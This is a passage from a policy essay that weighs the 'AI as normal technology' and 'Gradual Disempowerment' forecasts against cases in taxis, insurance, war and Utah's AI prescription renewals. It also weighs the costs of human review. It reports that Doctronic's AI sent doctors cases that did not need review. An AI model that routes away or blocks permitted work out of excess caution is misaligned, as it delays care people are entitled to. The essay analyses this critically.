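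Such a test is useful because it still applies when a person no longer takes part in each decision. California does fairly well with driverless taxis, since it collects crash reports and was willing to suspend Cruise's permit. Its main weakness is that the companies write the reports. Utah plans to check samples of Doctronic's renewals and can end the contract, but it hasn't said how bad the results would have to be before it did so.

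Insurance regulators do worse. They have the power to act, but they usually can't tell from a denial letter whether anyone read the file. Armies may do worst, since it can be impossible to find out whom a strike killed.

### How the forecasts fit the cases

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast fits airliners, criminal courts and taxis. Airlines still need two pilots, judges still decide for themselves, and Waymo has outlasted Cruise. Insurance and war fit *Gradual Disempowerment* better. Cigna kept the doctor's signature but removed nearly all of the doctor's work. Pentagon planners cite rivals' progress as a reason to move people out of individual decisions.

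Much of the difference is in who bears the consequences of mistakes. A taxi company pays for its crashes and can lose its permit. When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, the patient bears the loss, and the insurer saves money unless she appeals. Narayanan and Kapoor would make the insurer bear that loss, which is a good idea, but no regulator appears to have punished an insurer under the new state laws. In war, many of the people who suffer from a mistake live under another government and can neither sue nor vote.

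Losing human discretion would also matter more in an army than in a taxi. A city loses little when no driver can refuse a passenger, but a soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order protects people from their own government. Kulveit and colleagues are right that automated forces would weaken that protection, though a person who approves a target every 20 seconds also provides little of it.

The cases give less support to the idea that companies will use their profits to remove the remaining rules. Waymo funds a campaign in New York, but Uber backed a drivers' guild on the other side. California passed its law on automated dismissals even though many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters there. Money from automation isn't all spent on the same side, at least while some companies still profit from human workers.

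None of the cases can settle the dispute, because both forecasts extend far beyond the few years the cases cover. In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's social effects are hard to predict from the technology alone. This is a reason for caution about their own forecast too.

### What it costs to keep a person

When a machine really is better, requiring a human to decide has drawbacks, including reduced access to services. Utah's lawmakers say that AI prescription renewals will improve access to care, lower costs and reduce delays, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). The benefit would be greatest in rural areas with few doctors. Under the old rule, patients who have neither a good doctor nor money for an appointment may run out of medicine, while patients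 who have both lose little.

The same is true of legal help. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that justice would be fairer and more efficient if everyone had a "superintelligent lawyer". Rinehart replies that a human lawyer would still have to file the motion. He also cites research that found lawyers' advantage comes from navigating procedures and relationships, so legal knowledge alone might help less than Zuckerberg expects. But a rule that only lawyers may represent a tenant does little for her if she can't afford one, even if an AI's advice is imperfect.

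Human review also causes delay when an AI system is too cautious. Doctronic's AI, for example, sent doctors some cases that didn't need their review. TechTarget reports that Utah's AI office called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, but expects patients to have better access if the system can safely become less cautious. The delay is reasonable at first for the sake of safety, but it becomes harder to defend once there is good evidence that the system can identify which cases need a doctor.

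Driving is the clearest case in which requiring a human leads to avoidable errors. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, so a city that requires human taxi drivers probably accepts some avoidable crashes. The number depends on how many journeys driverless cars would replace.

Reviewers can also add errors, and they have to be more careful as the program they review improves. Suppose a program gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and the reviewer corrects half of those. She does more harm than good if she also overturns more than ten of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1%. If the program improves until only five are wrong and she still catches half, overturning just two or three of the 995 correct decisions cancels out her corrections. Few of the reviewers in the experiments came close to that standard.

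These arguments all depend on the machine being better at the job, and companies often claim this too early. Doctronic told Utah that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But the company reviewed those cases itself, and they involved urgent care, not renewals. Adam Oskowitz's claim that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" goes far beyond this evidence.

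Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worse failure. A sepsis-detection tool from Epic, an American maker of health-record software, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

A person can also contribute things that averages don't show. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a prescription renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash. A doctor then considers whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's AI also asks about side effects, but a patient may not think a rash is worth typing in.

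A rule that requires a doctor's signature but no review is the hardest to defend. The patient pays for a doctor and may wait for one, but the result is only as accurate as the machine. If a legislature believes that a doctor would catch errors, it should require enough time for her to review the result and check that she gets it. Otherwise, patients would be better off if it dropped the signature requirement and made the company prove its results and pay for its mistakes.
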